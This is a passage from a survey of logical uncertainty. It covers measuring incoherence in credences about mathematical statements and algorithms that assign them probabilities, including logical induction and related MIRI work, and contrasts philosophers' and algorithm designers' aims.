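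This excuses people who have not considered a compound, much as Gaifman's finite set does. But it does not by itself allow doubt about π, because the sixth decimal digit is a 2 in every state of the world that the standard theory includes. Anyone who prices a ticket that pays a dollar if that digit is a 2 must price it at a dollar to be coherent.

Seidenfeld and colleagues object that real people's gaps in reasoning don't follow the restrictions that Garber, Gaifman and de Finetti impose. They exempt Hacking from this objection but add that none of the four, Hacking included, explains how to make decisions. The first objection is fair to Garber and Gaifman, but the second is too harsh on Hacking, who showed how his agent could work out what a calculation was worth to her.

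The second way uses an assistant whom I. J. Good called the Statistician's Stooge. The statistician knows that π begins 3.14159 and wants the next digit. Her assistant draws a square inside a circle, with its corners touching the circle, so that it covers 2/π of the circle's area. He picks points in the circle at random and tells her only how many fall in "a certain region". Because she isn't told that the region is the square, she can be coherently uncertain about what share of the circle it covers, and she updates in the ordinary way. After 10^16 points, she is more than 99.9% sure that the share lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990. The assistant, who knows that the share is 2/π, can then report with the same confidence that the sixth digit is a 2.

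Using ten million billion random points to find one digit is very inefficient. The more serious problem is that the statistician stays coherent only because the assistant hides what the region is. If he told her, she would have evidence that determines the answer, and the axioms would require her to be certain of it. She also has to decide what he should hide, which means describing exactly which mathematical facts she has overlooked.

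The third way, which they prefer, is to concede that she is incoherent and measure by how much.

### The sure loss as a fraction

Ordinary coherence is all or nothing. If we round coherent credences to ten decimal places, they may no longer add up to exactly 1, and they then count as incoherent just as credences rounded to two places might. A measure of incoherence should distinguish these cases. It cannot rely on the size of the sure loss alone, because a bookmaker can double the loss by doubling the bets. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore divide the sure loss by an amount that grows with the bets, which they call the escrow, as if someone had to deposit money in advance to cover them.

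The agent with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain is certain to lose 20 cents on her two tickets. She could lose at most 60 cents on each ticket taken alone, for a total of $1.20. Her rate of loss is therefore 0.20/1.20, or one sixth. In general, when someone's credences in exclusive and exhaustive possibilities add up to q > 1, the rate of loss is (q − 1)/q.

The escrow must satisfy several conditions. For example, it must double when the bets double, and it may not exceed the sum of what the person whose risk it measures could lose on each bet. Many different escrows satisfy these conditions.

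| What the sure loss of 20 cents is divided by | Amount | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's possible losses on the two tickets, added up | $1.20 | 1/6 |
| The agent's largest possible loss on one ticket | $0.60 | 1/3 |
| The bookmaker's possible losses on the two tickets, added up | $0.80 | 1/4 |
| The face value of the two tickets | $2.00 | 1/10 |

The choice also affects comparisons between people. Someone with a credence of 0.4 in rain and 0.4 in no rain is off by the same amount in the other direction. The bookmaker buys both tickets from her for 80 cents and collects a dollar, so she loses 20 cents. Divided by face value, her loss is again 1/10. She risks 60 cents on each ticket she sells, so her loss divided by the amount she risks is 0.20/1.20, or one sixth, also as before. Credences of 0.3 and 0.5 would give the same sure loss and the same total risk.

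The measures give different results when there are three possibilities. Suppose one person gives three exclusive and exhaustive candidates credences of 0.4 each, a total of 1.2, and another gives them 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, a total of 0.8. A bookmaker can take 20 cents from either person by trading one $1 ticket on each candidate. The total face value is $3 in both cases, so the two are equally incoherent when the loss is divided by face value. But the first person buys the tickets and risks $1.20, while the second sells them and risks $2.20. Dividing the loss by the amount risked gives rates of loss of 1/6 for the first and 1/11 for the second.

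The bookmaker's best set of bets can also depend on whose risk the loss is divided by. If the agent's credences in the three candidates are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, the bookmaker maximizes the agent's rate of loss by selling one ticket on each candidate, which gives 0.50/1.50, or 1/3. If he divides by his own risk instead, he does better by leaving out the third ticket, which gives 0.30/0.70, or 3/7.

### Measuring doubt about a theorem

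Only the last row of the first table is of much use for mathematics. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in a theorem loses ten cents on each ticket she sells. Since the theorem cannot be false, ten cents is also the most she could lose, so her rate of loss is 1. Her rate is also 1 with a credence of 0.1, because she loses 90 cents out of a possible 90. The bookmaker risks nothing in either case, so calculating his version of the rate would require dividing by zero.

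Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore use the face value, which they call the neutral rate. This rate is 0.1 for the first credence and 0.9 for the second. For any quantity that mathematics fixes, the neutral rate of a single price is the price's distance from the true value. On this measure, Gaifman's agent is incoherent by about 0.996 when its credence that 2^400 − 593 is prime is 1/277, and by 0.0003 after ten tests.

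They also show that an incoherent person has reason to keep using Bayesian methods. Suppose her credences in three exclusive and exhaustive candidate answers, 2, 4 and 7, are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, which add up to only 0.9. She must now price a bet on 7 that is cancelled if the answer is 4. By their theorem, any price from about 53 to 60 cents leaves her rate of loss no higher than before. The usual ratio, 0.4/(0.3 + 0.4), gives 57 cents, which is within that range.

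With the same approach, the statistician no longer needs her assistant. She knows that the region is the square and that its share of the circle is 2/π, but she starts by treating every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Her price for the share is then 0.5, and her neutral rate is about 0.137. If 61 of the first 100 random points fall in the square, Bayes' theorem moves her price to about 0.608 and her neutral rate to about 0.029. An unlucky run of points could raise the rate for a while, but Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that it almost surely tends to zero as points accumulate. The result requires the probabilities she assigns to the data, given each possible share, to be coherent. It shows how an incoherent person can learn from a random computation, but does not cover learning from a proof.

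### Whether getting closer helps

In *Coherence as an Ideal of Rationality* (1996), Lyle Zynda argued that an unreachable ideal such as coherence can still guide us if we can make sense of coming closer to it. As Christensen reports, Zynda developed a notion of closeness to coherence and held that coherence imposes obligations that other considerations can outweigh. Christensen compares coherence to the efficiency of cars. No engine is perfectly efficient, but more efficiency is better, other things being equal.

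Julia Staffel argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) that becoming more coherent can reduce a person's exposure to sure losses and make her credences more accurate, even if she never becomes fully coherent. This holds only if she approaches coherence in the right way, as the agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain shows.

| Credences in rain and no rain | Sure loss on two tickets | Squared error if it rains | Squared error if it doesn't |
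|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | $0.20 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.55 and 0.55 | $0.10 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | $0.10 | 0.41 | 0.61 |

Both changes halve the sure loss. Lowering the two credences together also makes her more accurate whatever the weather, while lowering only the second makes her less accurate if it stays dry. So reducing the sure loss does not guarantee greater accuracy. She can still find a change that does both, because she knows exactly one of the two sentences is true.

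If a conjecture is unproved, she doesn't know whether raising or lowering her credence in it would make her more coherent. At a credence of 0.7, her neutral rate is 0.3 if the conjecture is a theorem and 0.7 if its negation is. Raising her credence to 0.8 brings her closer to coherence in the first case and takes her further away in the second. To find out which case holds, she has to prove or refute the conjecture, and by then she no longer needs the measure. For large sets of credences, even the logical relations that a simple procedure could check may take too long to work out.

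An observer who has the proof can still use the rate to judge how far the reasoner was from coherence. The reasoner can calculate part of the rate herself by counting only the sure losses that follow from logical facts she knows. But that part measures only her distance from Hacking's weakened axioms, so it is zero if she obeys them, however many theorems she doubts.

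## Algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements

A program that reasons about mathematics has to compute its credences, so proving that suitable credences exist is not enough. No program can compute coherent credences for every sentence of arithmetic while giving the axioms credence 1. If one could, it would give every theorem 1 and every sentence the axioms refute 0, so we could tell the two apart by checking whether the credence was above 1/2. Logicians have proved that no program can always do this, even if any answer is allowed for sentences the axioms neither prove nor refute. At best, a program can produce a series of approximations that become coherent in the limit.

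### Probabilities that exist but cannot be approximated

In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012) asked what probability a sentence should have, given the probabilities of other sentences. They worked in higher-order logic, which can generalize about functions and properties as well as objects, and so can state most ordinary mathematics directly. They wanted probabilities that agree with deductive logic and let an agent learn general laws from instances, and they relied mainly on two conditions to achieve this.

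The Gaifman condition, from a 1964 paper by Haim Gaifman, concerns sentences such as "every number has property F". It requires the probability of such a sentence to equal the limit of the probabilities of "0 has F", "0 and 1 have F", and so on. The Cournot condition, named after Antoine-Augustin Cournot, requires sentences that could be true to have a probability above zero. An agent needs this because conditionalization never raises a credence of zero.

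Together, the conditions let an agent learn a generalization from its cases. Suppose its credence in "every number has F" is 0.01. The Gaifman condition makes its credence that the first n numbers all have F fall towards 0.01 as n grows. If that credence is 0.02 for some n, and the agent checks those n numbers and finds no exception, its credence in the generalization rises to 0.01/0.02, or 0.5. Checking more numbers without finding an exception brings it as close to 1 as we like.

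The strongest form of the Cournot condition requires a probability above zero for every sentence that is true in some logically possible interpretation, which conflicts with the Gaifman condition. Let C be the sentence "no number encodes a proof of a contradiction from the axioms of arithmetic". If the axioms are consistent, they prove each instance of C, such as the claim that 17 encodes no such proof. The Gaifman condition therefore requires a probability of 1 for C and 0 for "not C". But Kurt Gödel proved that consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove C, so "not C" is true in some interpretation, and the strong Cournot condition requires its probability to be above zero. Hutter and colleagues show that a weaker Cournot condition avoids the conflict, and they prove that some probabilities satisfy both it and the Gaifman condition. They construct these probabilities by assigning weights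 to interpretations and giving each sentence the total weight of the interpretations in which it is true.

No program can carry out these constructions. An agent that knows simple sums and meets the Gaifman condition is certain of every truth of arithmetic. If "every number has F" is true and each of its instances has credence 1, the condition gives the generalization credence 1 too. If "some number has F" is true and a true instance has credence 1, the whole sentence also has credence 1. Starting from sums such as 2 + 2 = 4, repeating these two steps leads to every arithmetical truth, including those that can't be proved from the axioms. Computable approximations can't converge to such credences. If they did, a formula of arithmetic could define their limit and therefore arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible.

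Will Sawin and Abram Demski found a sharper obstacle in 2013, at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers produced much of the later work. MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced the result. If a computable sequence of probability assignments has some plausible coherence properties and approaches 1 for every true generalization whose cases we can check one by one, it must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true statements of the more complex form "for every x there is a y such that...". The twin prime conjecture has this form, since it claims that above every number there is a pair of primes that differ by 2.

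### Storing credences in pairs

Another approach, which Paul Christiano took in *Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics* (2014), is to relax the coherence requirements until a program can satisfy them. According to MIRI's *New report* on this work, his algorithm is tractable, assigns probabilities to sentences of first-order logic, and updates them on observations. The main difficulty was to find constraints weak enough for a limited reasoner to satisfy but strong enough to support useful inferences and correct updates. Christiano also treats a mathematical theory as a hidden structure that constrains what we observe, so physical observations can be evidence about abstract mathematics.

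*A tractable interpretable formulation of approximate conditioning for pairwise specified probability distributions*, a post from a later MIRI workshop, explains one part of the design. A full probability distribution over 100 sentences needs a weight for each combination of truth values, about 10^30 weights. If a program stores only its credence in each sentence and in each conjunction of two, it needs 5,050 numbers.

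We can arrange these numbers in a square table, with P(A and B) in the row for A and the column for B. If the credences are coherent, the table is positive semidefinite. This means that if we assign any multipliers to the sentences, add up the multipliers of the true ones and square the total, the average square calculated from the table is never negative. A computer can check this condition quickly, but it is weaker than coherence. If P(A) is 0.9 and P(B) is 0.4, the table for these two sentences passes the check when P(A and B) is at most 0.6, although a coherent credence in "A and B" cannot exceed 0.4.

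Storing only some probabilities also makes updating harder. When the program learns A, it can set its new credence in B to P(A and B)/P(A), but its new credence in "B and C" depends on P(A and B and C), which it has not stored. According to the post, Christiano solves this by treating the table as if it described a multidimensional bell curve and choosing the new table using relative entropy, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. A formula then gives the new table directly. However, the new credence in B may not equal P(A and B)/P(A), so the program no longer conditionalizes in the ordinary sense.

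The post proposes a different bell curve that restores the ratio, but it can produce credences outside the range from 0 to 1. Suppose three sentences each have credence 1/3, and the program treats any two of them as almost incompatible. Conditioning on the first two being true then gives the third a credence of about −1, because the bell curve captures little more than the fact that the three truth values add up to about 1.

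### A market in mathematical claims

Earlier algorithms whose probabilities became coherent in the limit came with few guarantees about those probabilities at any finite time. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* points out that this is a serious weakness, because the axioms of arithmetic prove the output of every computation that finishes. Coherence in the limit therefore only guarantees that the algorithm will eventually be certain of the output, which it could have learned by running the computation. Before then, a useful reasoner should respect relations between claims it has not yet proved, such as that a computation can't output both 0 and 1, and should give similar claims probabilities that match how often such claims are true. Researchers had achieved each of these separately but had trouble combining them.

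In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues derived both from a single condition. They imagine a market that opens once a day. Shares in a sentence work like the tickets in a Dutch book, and the price of a share is the reasoner's credence in the sentence. A slow theorem prover adds proved sentences to a list, which will eventually include every theorem.

The traders are programs. On day n, a trader issues orders that specify how many shares of each sentence it buys or sells at each possible set of prices. The size of an order must vary continuously with the prices. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to write its orders for day n grows no faster than some power of n.

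To define exploitation, we need to value shares in sentences that nobody has yet proved or disproved. A world is plausible on day n if it makes each sentence true or false, follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and makes every theorem listed by day n true. In each plausible world, we add up a trader's cash and the value of its shares, counting shares it has sold as debts. A trader exploits the market if these totals, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

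Suppose the market prices both a conjecture and its negation at 60 cents every day. As in the Dutch book on rain, a trader can sell one share of each for a sure gain of 20 cents a day, so it exploits the market. If the prices are wrong for only 1,000 days, the trader makes $200 and then stops, and a limited gain like this doesn't count as exploitation. A logical inductor can therefore make this mistake for a long time, but not forever.

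Hacking's bookmaker could use only what the agent already knew. Garrabrant and colleagues instead limit the time a trader can spend on each day's orders. Some traders may therefore use a pattern that the prices do not yet reflect, and the prices must come to reflect it to stop those traders from profiting indefinitely.

### What the traders force the prices to do

Several properties can be proved by describing a trader that would profit if they failed. For example, the price of each sentence must converge. If it moved back and forth forever between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40 and sell at 60, gaining 20 cents each time with at most 40 cents at risk.

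The limiting prices must also be coherent. Suppose A implies B, but A's price settles ten cents above B's. Once the implication is on the list of theorems, no plausible world makes A true and B false. A trader that sells a share of A and buys a share of B each day then gains at least ten cents a day. These are the same two bets as in the Dutch book against someone who has missed an entailment, but they are safe for the trader only after the implication has been proved.

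The market can also get ahead of the proofs. Take a program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and let the nth sentence be "on input n, the output is below 3". Suppose each of these sentences has a proof, but the theorem prover needs until day 2^n to find the nth one. A trader can wait until the price of the nth sentence on day n is below 90 cents, buy one share, hold it until the proof appears, collect a dollar and look for another share to buy. It never has more than 90 cents at risk, and it gains at least ten cents each time. If the price were too low on infinitely many days, its profit would have no limit. So from some day on, the price of the nth sentence on day n must be at least 90 cents, although most of the proofs are still far off. The same argument works for 99 cents or any other price below a dollar. (The full proof has to adjust the size of the purchases, since orders must vary continuously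 with the price.)

This provides the "timely" learning that a guarantee about the limit does not provide. It applies to any sequence of theorems that a program can generate efficiently, even if nobody has a general proof covering all of them.

The traders also prevent unjustified certainty. Suppose the price of a sentence falls towards zero even though the theorem prover never refutes it. A trader can buy one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, another at 12.5 cents or less, and so on. The trader spends at most a dollar in total, but the sentence remains true in some plausible world, where the value of the trader's shares grows without limit. So the price must stay above some positive number.

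The last argument also applies to the sentence "not C", which claims that the axioms of arithmetic lead to a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, they never refute "not C", so its limiting price is above zero and the limiting price of C is below a dollar, even though the theorem prover confirms C for one number after another. Logical inductors therefore violate the Gaifman condition, which Hutter and colleagues had kept. Sawin and Demski's result shows that a computable method had to give up something, but a mathematician who trusts the axioms may still find it odd that the price of C doesn't converge to a dollar.

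Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted, several of them from Savage and Hacking. They designed their algorithm to have two of these properties, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that it has versions of ten others. They consider it unclear whether logical inductors handle old evidence correctly, so their work does not settle the dispute about Einstein and Mercury.

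### How the algorithm sets its prices

The market has to resist infinitely many traders at once, so it is not obvious that any computable prices meet the condition. The algorithm starts with the easy case of resisting a single trader.

Suppose a trader deals in one sentence, and at a price of p dollars it orders 10 × (0.7 − p) shares. It buys two shares at 50 cents, sells three at a dollar, and does nothing at 70 cents. For any order that depends continuously on the price of one sentence, there is a price at which the trader cannot gain. Either the order is zero at some price, or the trader still buys at a dollar or still sells at zero, where it has nothing to gain. For many sentences at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result about continuous functions, guarantees a set of prices at which the trader cannot gain. The algorithm searches for prices that come close enough to keep the trader's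 gain on day n below 2^−n dollars, so its total gain over all days is at most a dollar.

The algorithm next combines all the efficient traders into one. A program can list them by going through all programs and all time limits that count as efficient. The algorithm makes a copy of each trader with a budget of $1, another with a budget of $2, and so on. It scales down any order that could make a copy lose more than its budget in some plausible world. It then divides the orders of trader number k with budget b by 2^(k+b) and adds up the results, including more traders each day. Even if every copy loses its whole budget, the combined trader loses at most $2.

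Suppose one of the original traders exploits the market and never falls more than $5 into debt. Its copy with a $6 budget never has to scale down an order, so it makes an unlimited profit. The combined trader shrinks that copy's orders by a fixed factor, which still leaves an unlimited profit, and the other copies can reduce it by at most $2, so the combined trader would also make an unlimited profit. But the market's prices limit the combined trader's gain to $1, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

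The liar sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" shows why orders have to be continuous. A trader should buy it at 40 cents, because it is then true, and sell it at 60 cents, because it is then false. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would leave the market with no safe price. With continuous orders, the trader's orders shrink as the price approaches 50 cents, and a logical inductor's prices for such sentences converge to 50 cents.

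### The 10^100th digit of π

The digits of π show how the market behaves when its traders find no pattern to exploit. Efficient traders have enough time on day n to compute the nth digit, so the example needs a much later one. Let the sentence for day n be "the 10^nth decimal digit of π is a 7". On day 100, the sentence is about the 10^100th digit.

Suppose that 7s fill a tenth of these positions in the long run, and the market keeps pricing the sentences at 20 cents. A trader that sells one share receives 20 cents and pays out a dollar one time in ten, so it gains ten cents on average. If it keeps its bets small and waits for old ones to settle before making many new ones, its profit grows without limit. At a price of ten cents, this strategy earns nothing, and a trader could profit only by picking out positions where 7s are more or less common than usual. If no efficient program can do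 that, the price must approach ten cents. It is plausible but unproved that 7s have this long-run frequency and that no efficient program can pick out such positions.

The prices for the ten possible digits must also approach a total of a dollar, because otherwise a trader could profit by buying or selling all ten shares together, without knowing anything about π. Hacking's weakened axioms require the same total, but they also allow a credence of 0.91 in a 9 and 0.01 in each of the other digits for no reason. Garrabrant and colleagues regard this as the main weakness of earlier proposals, which relax the axioms until a proof is found but don't determine what the credences should be before then. A logical inductor that favoured 9s in this way every day would lose money to some trader.

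Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's credences on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. On any particular day, such as day 100, it can therefore have a credence of 0.9 in both a sentence and its negation, or a credence of zero in a theorem proved a week earlier. This means the definition can't be used to judge the sudoku solver's credences this afternoon. It applies to an endless history of credences, whereas Hacking's and Gaifman's conditions apply to an agent at one moment.

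A program also cannot calculate how long we would have to wait. If it could give, for each sentence, a day after which the price stays within 25 cents of its limit, we could run the market until that day and check whether the price was above or below 50 cents. This would separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do.

The algorithm is also extremely slow. To keep a trader within its budget, it must find the trader's worst result across all plausible worlds, and the number of these worlds can double with each unsettled sentence. It must also search for the prices of many sentences at once, and it simulates more traders each day. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It also doesn't select which questions to work on. It would give Savage's bettor a price for each possible digit, but wouldn't determine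 whether he should compute the correct one.

### Fair bets on a whole class of questions

A limited reasoner may not need to assign credences to every sentence of a language. *Thoughts on logical Dutch book arguments* separates that task from the narrower task of designing a quick calculation that predicts the result of a slow one. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, builds a theory of the narrower task.

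MacFie starts with a class of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given number is prime. A plausibility function takes any question in the class and returns a number between 0 and 1, which represents a fair price for a bet on "yes". The questions have to form a class because a program can print the best answer to a single question, such as whether π is normal, without any reasoning. MacFie also requires that some algorithm, however slow, can answer every question in the class, since otherwise a bet might never pay out.

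Several functions may be fast enough, and MacFie compares them by a scoring rule such as squared error, which must be averaged. For example, each question might ask whether some remote digit of π is a 7, with a tenth of the answers being "yes".

| Price for every question | Squared error if "yes" | Squared error if "no" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

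If we judged a function by its worst case, 0.5 would score better than 0.1, even though it would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of 0.5. By this standard, 0.5 is the best answer to any problem that the function cannot solve exactly. MacFie therefore assumes a probability distribution over the questions and prefers the function with the lowest average error among those that run within a fixed limit, for example in a time that grows as a power of the question's length.

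On this account, a reasoner learns by getting more time or computing power. MacFie writes p(h | S) for the plausibility of h given resources S, where S takes the place of evidence. A larger S allows more functions, and the best of these may assign h a different plausibility. Unlike conditionalization, this doesn't give a formula for computing the new plausibility from the old one. The account also has no separate requirement of coherence. A function that assigns 0.6 to both a sentence and its negation is not wrong in itself, but lowering both values to 0.5 makes it more accurate, so a better function is usually available.

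The probability assigned to a statement still depends on the class we put it in. MacFie's example is a conjecture Gödel discussed, which says that for each n there is at least one digit other than 0 between the nth and the n²th digits of π. Gödel thought that its probability approaches 1 as we verify it for larger n. The logician George Boolos asked how anyone would calculate that probability, and for which n it would exceed 0.999. MacFie replies that some general estimation methods are better than others, but that any single figure is partly subjective because it depends on the choice of class and distribution. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger has predicted that a paper around the year 2100 might claim to show that Goldbach's conjecture is true with a probability above 0.99999. If MacFie is right, two careful mathematicians could disagree about such a figure without either making a mistake.

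### Evidence from a speaker who chooses what to reveal

Computation also causes problems when someone selects the evidence. In the Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors. A contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is and never reveals it, opens door 3 to show a goat. If the contestant conditionalizes only on "there is a goat behind door 3", she gives doors 1 and 2 a credence of 1/2 each. But the host was certain to open door 3 if the car was behind door 2, and would open it only half the time if the car was behind door 1. If she conditionalizes on "the host opened door 3", she gets the right answer, 2/3 for door 2. The standard Bayesian advice is therefore to update on the fact that someone showed you the evidence.

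Abram Demski argues in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* that no program can follow this advice in general, even if it knows very little logic. A listener hears a series of statements from a speaker, and Demski makes three assumptions about the listener's credences:

- For any set of statements that a program could list, the listener gives some credence to the speaker listing exactly that set.
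- The listener trusts the speaker, so P(X given that the speaker claims X) = 1 whenever the listener thinks the speaker might claim X.
- P(X) + P(not X) is never more than 1.

Only the last assumption is about logic, and it allows the listener to doubt long proofs, short proofs and even tautologies. Yet Demski concludes that no program can compute credences that meet all three assumptions.

Suppose a speaker recites all the theorems of arithmetic in a particular order, and a listener starts with a credence of 0.01 that this will happen. As the recital goes on, the prior probability of the statements heard so far falls towards 0.01, because every other possible recital eventually differs from this one. Once it is below 0.02, the listener's credence in the full recital is above 1/2, and so is its credence that the speaker will eventually claim any given theorem. Since the listener trusts the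 speaker, its credence in the theorem must also be above 1/2, and its credence in a sentence that the axioms refute must be below 1/2. If a program could compute these credences, it could separate the theorems from the refutable sentences.

Demski labels the result "Theorem(/Conjecture)" and only sketches the proof. He was unsure whether the first assumption has to mention a particular order of recital. A commenter argues that it doesn't, because a listener that gives some credence to a recital of the theorems must give some to a recital in some particular order.

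Other commenters doubt that the result has much to do with filtered evidence. One attributes the result to the assumption that the speaker is honest in everything they will ever claim, and suggests that trusting the speaker only about claims made within the next 1,000 steps could be easier to compute. Demski answers that such a listener could not even consider that a speaker might be perfectly honest. Another commenter thinks the difficulty comes from reasoning now about all the future output of an endless process, whether or not the speaker is honest. Demski replies that standard probability theory requires this, because if a hypothesis implies a future claim, the listener's credence in the claim has to reflect that immediately.

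That reply also shows how a limited reasoner could avoid the proof's conclusion, because the proof allows the listener to be ignorant about arithmetic but assumes full coherence about what the speaker will say. Hacking's agent could have a credence of 0.6 in the recital and 0.3 that the speaker will claim a particular theorem, as long as it did not know that the sentence was a theorem. Demski recommends partial hypotheses, which make predictions about some questions and leave others open. The traders in a logical inductor work this way, since each can specialize in a few kinds of sentence.

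A logical inductor also doesn't need to update on having been shown the evidence. In Demski's view, it can learn "there is a goat behind door 3" without learning how the goat was revealed. If it faces the Monty Hall problem repeatedly and keeps pricing the other unopened door at 50 cents, a trader can buy that door every time, win two times out of three, and gain about 17 cents a share on average, so the price has to rise. Demski still finds the standard Bayesian treatment compelling in practice, and admits that he lacks a convincing everyday case where it fails.

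## How the aims of philosophers and algorithm designers differ

Philosophers mostly want to know whether someone who doubts a theorem can be rational, and how a discovery in logic should change her other opinions. Algorithm designers want a procedure that produces the credences, predicts well and preferably terminates. Given these different aims, it is not really a failure that nobody could program a computer from Hacking's axioms or Garber's theorems, or that we can't use a logical inductor's prices to judge whether Einstein was right to become more confident in November 1915.

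### A calculator and a robot

Garber drew a similar contrast between two ways of being a Bayesian. A global Bayesian wants to build a "scientific robot" that takes in all our information and returns the right credence in every sentence of science. Garber thought this implausible because the robot would need one permanent language that could express every hypothesis and every piece of evidence, and he doubted that one exists. Even if it did, scientists and decision makers would have little use for it, because they work on one problem at a time. He compared his own theory to a hand-held calculator. The user enters the few sentences that matter and her starting credences, and the calculator works out how a discovery should change those credences.

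The calculator's user picks the sentences, decides how confident she is in each, and recognizes a proof when she sees one. A designer who wants a robot to do the whole job would have to write a procedure for each of these tasks, and that would be most of the difficulty in building it.

Garber asked whether a model of logical learning determines the new credences, whether it treats proofs and observations alike, and whether it can explain the force of old evidence. None of these tests concerns time or memory. For Garber's account to fit the history of science, Einstein must also have been unsure of the entailment before he discovered it, and the discovery must have raised his confidence. Garber left that research for later, but reported that Glymour, in discussion after a talk, suggested that Einstein's case fits. Hacking likewise offered models of reasonable behaviour, which can succeed even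 if no computer could run them.

An algorithm designer has much less reason than a philosopher to treat proofs and observations alike. Garber objected to separate rules for the two because he thought ignorance of logic was no worse than ignorance of fact, but a designer can use two separate procedures if they work.

Garber also thought it made no theoretical difference whether we picture Bayesians as police who correct our errors or as engineers describing an ideal learning machine that never needs correcting. He was right for his purposes, since the rules are the same in both pictures. But the difference matters to a designer, because producing beliefs that follow the rules can be harder than checking existing ones, just as solving a sudoku is harder than checking a completed one.

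### What designers put on their lists

Hutter and colleagues first want probabilities over sentences to be consistent with what the agent already knows, which any philosopher would accept. Their other requirements are mostly about performance. They want a consistent inference procedure that agrees with deductive logic when the probabilities are 0 or 1, and an agent that learns from data and can confirm general laws. They also look for the least biased way to extend credences in a few sentences to all the others, which a philosopher who lets each person choose her own starting credences doesn't need.

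Christiano's aim was closer to engineering. MIRI describes his report as a broad look at probabilistic reasoning and epistemology "from an algorithmic perspective", and its main contribution is an algorithm meant to be tractable. He also discussed what these ideas might mean for general intelligence, which few of the philosophers had in mind.

Philosophers and algorithm designers can prove the same thing for different reasons. *On Learning to Prove* (2019) describes a system of beliefs about sentences of first-order logic and proves that it can give logically equivalent sentences different probabilities. A philosopher would have to argue that such beliefs can be rational. A program that is still learning to prove theorems can hardly avoid them, because if it had to give equivalent sentences equal probabilities, it would need a finished theorem prover before it could assign any.

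### A table with 2^120 rows

Suppose a scientist uses Garber's local language to compare ten hypotheses with ten pieces of evidence. She needs 20 atomic sentences for these, plus a sentence "h entails e" for each of the 100 pairs, which makes 120. Each can be true or false, so her table would need a row for each of 2^120 combinations, or about 1.3 × 10^36 rows, compared with eight in Garber's table for Einstein. Storing a weight for every row would take more than 10^23 disks if each disk held ten trillion weights.

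Garber's condition (K*) excludes every row in which h is true, h entails e, and e is false. This removes more than 99.6% of the rows but still leaves about 4.5 × 10^33. If she is already certain of all ten pieces of evidence, 2^110 rows remain, and (K*) excludes none of them.

The size of the table didn't matter for Garber's proofs. To show that discovering one entailment can support a theory, he fixed the total weight of each of four groups of rows and allowed any weights within a group that added up to its total. An algorithm designer has to find a shorter description of the whole table. The shortest treats the 120 sentences as independent and stores one number for each, but then discovering that one sentence is true never changes the credence in another.

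When the evidence is certain, a better compromise is to store the credence in each hypothesis and, for each entailment, its probability if the hypothesis is true and its probability if the hypothesis is false. This takes 210 numbers. It reproduces Garber's example exactly, with a credence of 0.4 in h and probabilities of 3/4 and 1/6 for the entailment. But it treats the hypotheses as unrelated, so a success for general relativity could never count against Newton's theory. Every way of storing fewer numbers introduces some error, and the designer has to decide which errors are tolerable.

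Schwarz would like a theory of limited reasoners that doesn't assume they store information as sentences, or in any other particular format. That is a reasonable hope for a theory that has to cover people, but an algorithm designer has to choose a format before the program can store anything.

### How hard it is to check for coherence

Garber's agent must know every tautology of its local language. He considered this a modest demand compared with logical omniscience, but a computer that works through truth tables could not feasibly meet it for a language with 120 atomic sentences. Other methods are faster for many sentences, but no known method is fast for all of them. A single row of the truth table, which is quick to check, is enough to show that a sentence is not a tautology, but a tautology may have no comparably short proof.

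Checking whether credences are coherent is at least as hard as checking whether a sentence is a tautology, because a credence of 0 in a sentence is coherent exactly when the sentence is not a tautology.

Suppose someone has credences in 120 long compounds of the 120 atomic sentences. Her credences are coherent if some set of weights on the rows of the truth table reproduces all of them. By a theorem in geometry, if any set of weights does this, then one does it using at most 121 rows. So if she is coherent, a short list of rows and weights can prove it, and a computer can check that list easily, though finding it is hard.

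It seems to be harder to prove that someone is incoherent than to prove that she is coherent. A bookmaker can write down a Dutch book of at most 120 bets, but he has to show that she loses in every row of a truth table with up to 2^120 rows. No general shortcut is known. An agent could therefore be open to a sure loss that neither she nor any bookmaker could find in practice. This matters a great deal to someone who wants a program to avoid incoherence, but hardly matters to a philosopher who uses the Dutch book to explain what is wrong with incoherence.

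Designers often face a related task, which Baldi and Hosni describe as finding the narrowest range for the probability of a conclusion, given limits on the probabilities of the premises. If A has probability 0.9 and "if A then B" has probability 0.8, then the probability of B must lie between 0.7 and 0.8. This range is easy to calculate with two short premises but hard with many long ones, so Baldi and Hosni limit the number of suppositions the agent can make.

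### The price of an open mind

Gaifman and Snir call a prior dogmatic to the extent that it gives consistent sentences a credence of 0, because conditionalization can never raise that credence. They studied languages that combine arithmetic with empirical sentences such as "toss number 13 lands heads". They sorted the sentences into levels, mainly by how deeply they nest "for every" and "there is", and sorted priors by how hard their values are to define. They proved that a less dogmatic prior must be harder to define. A prior that gives every consistent sentence at one level a credence above 0 must lie at a higher level.

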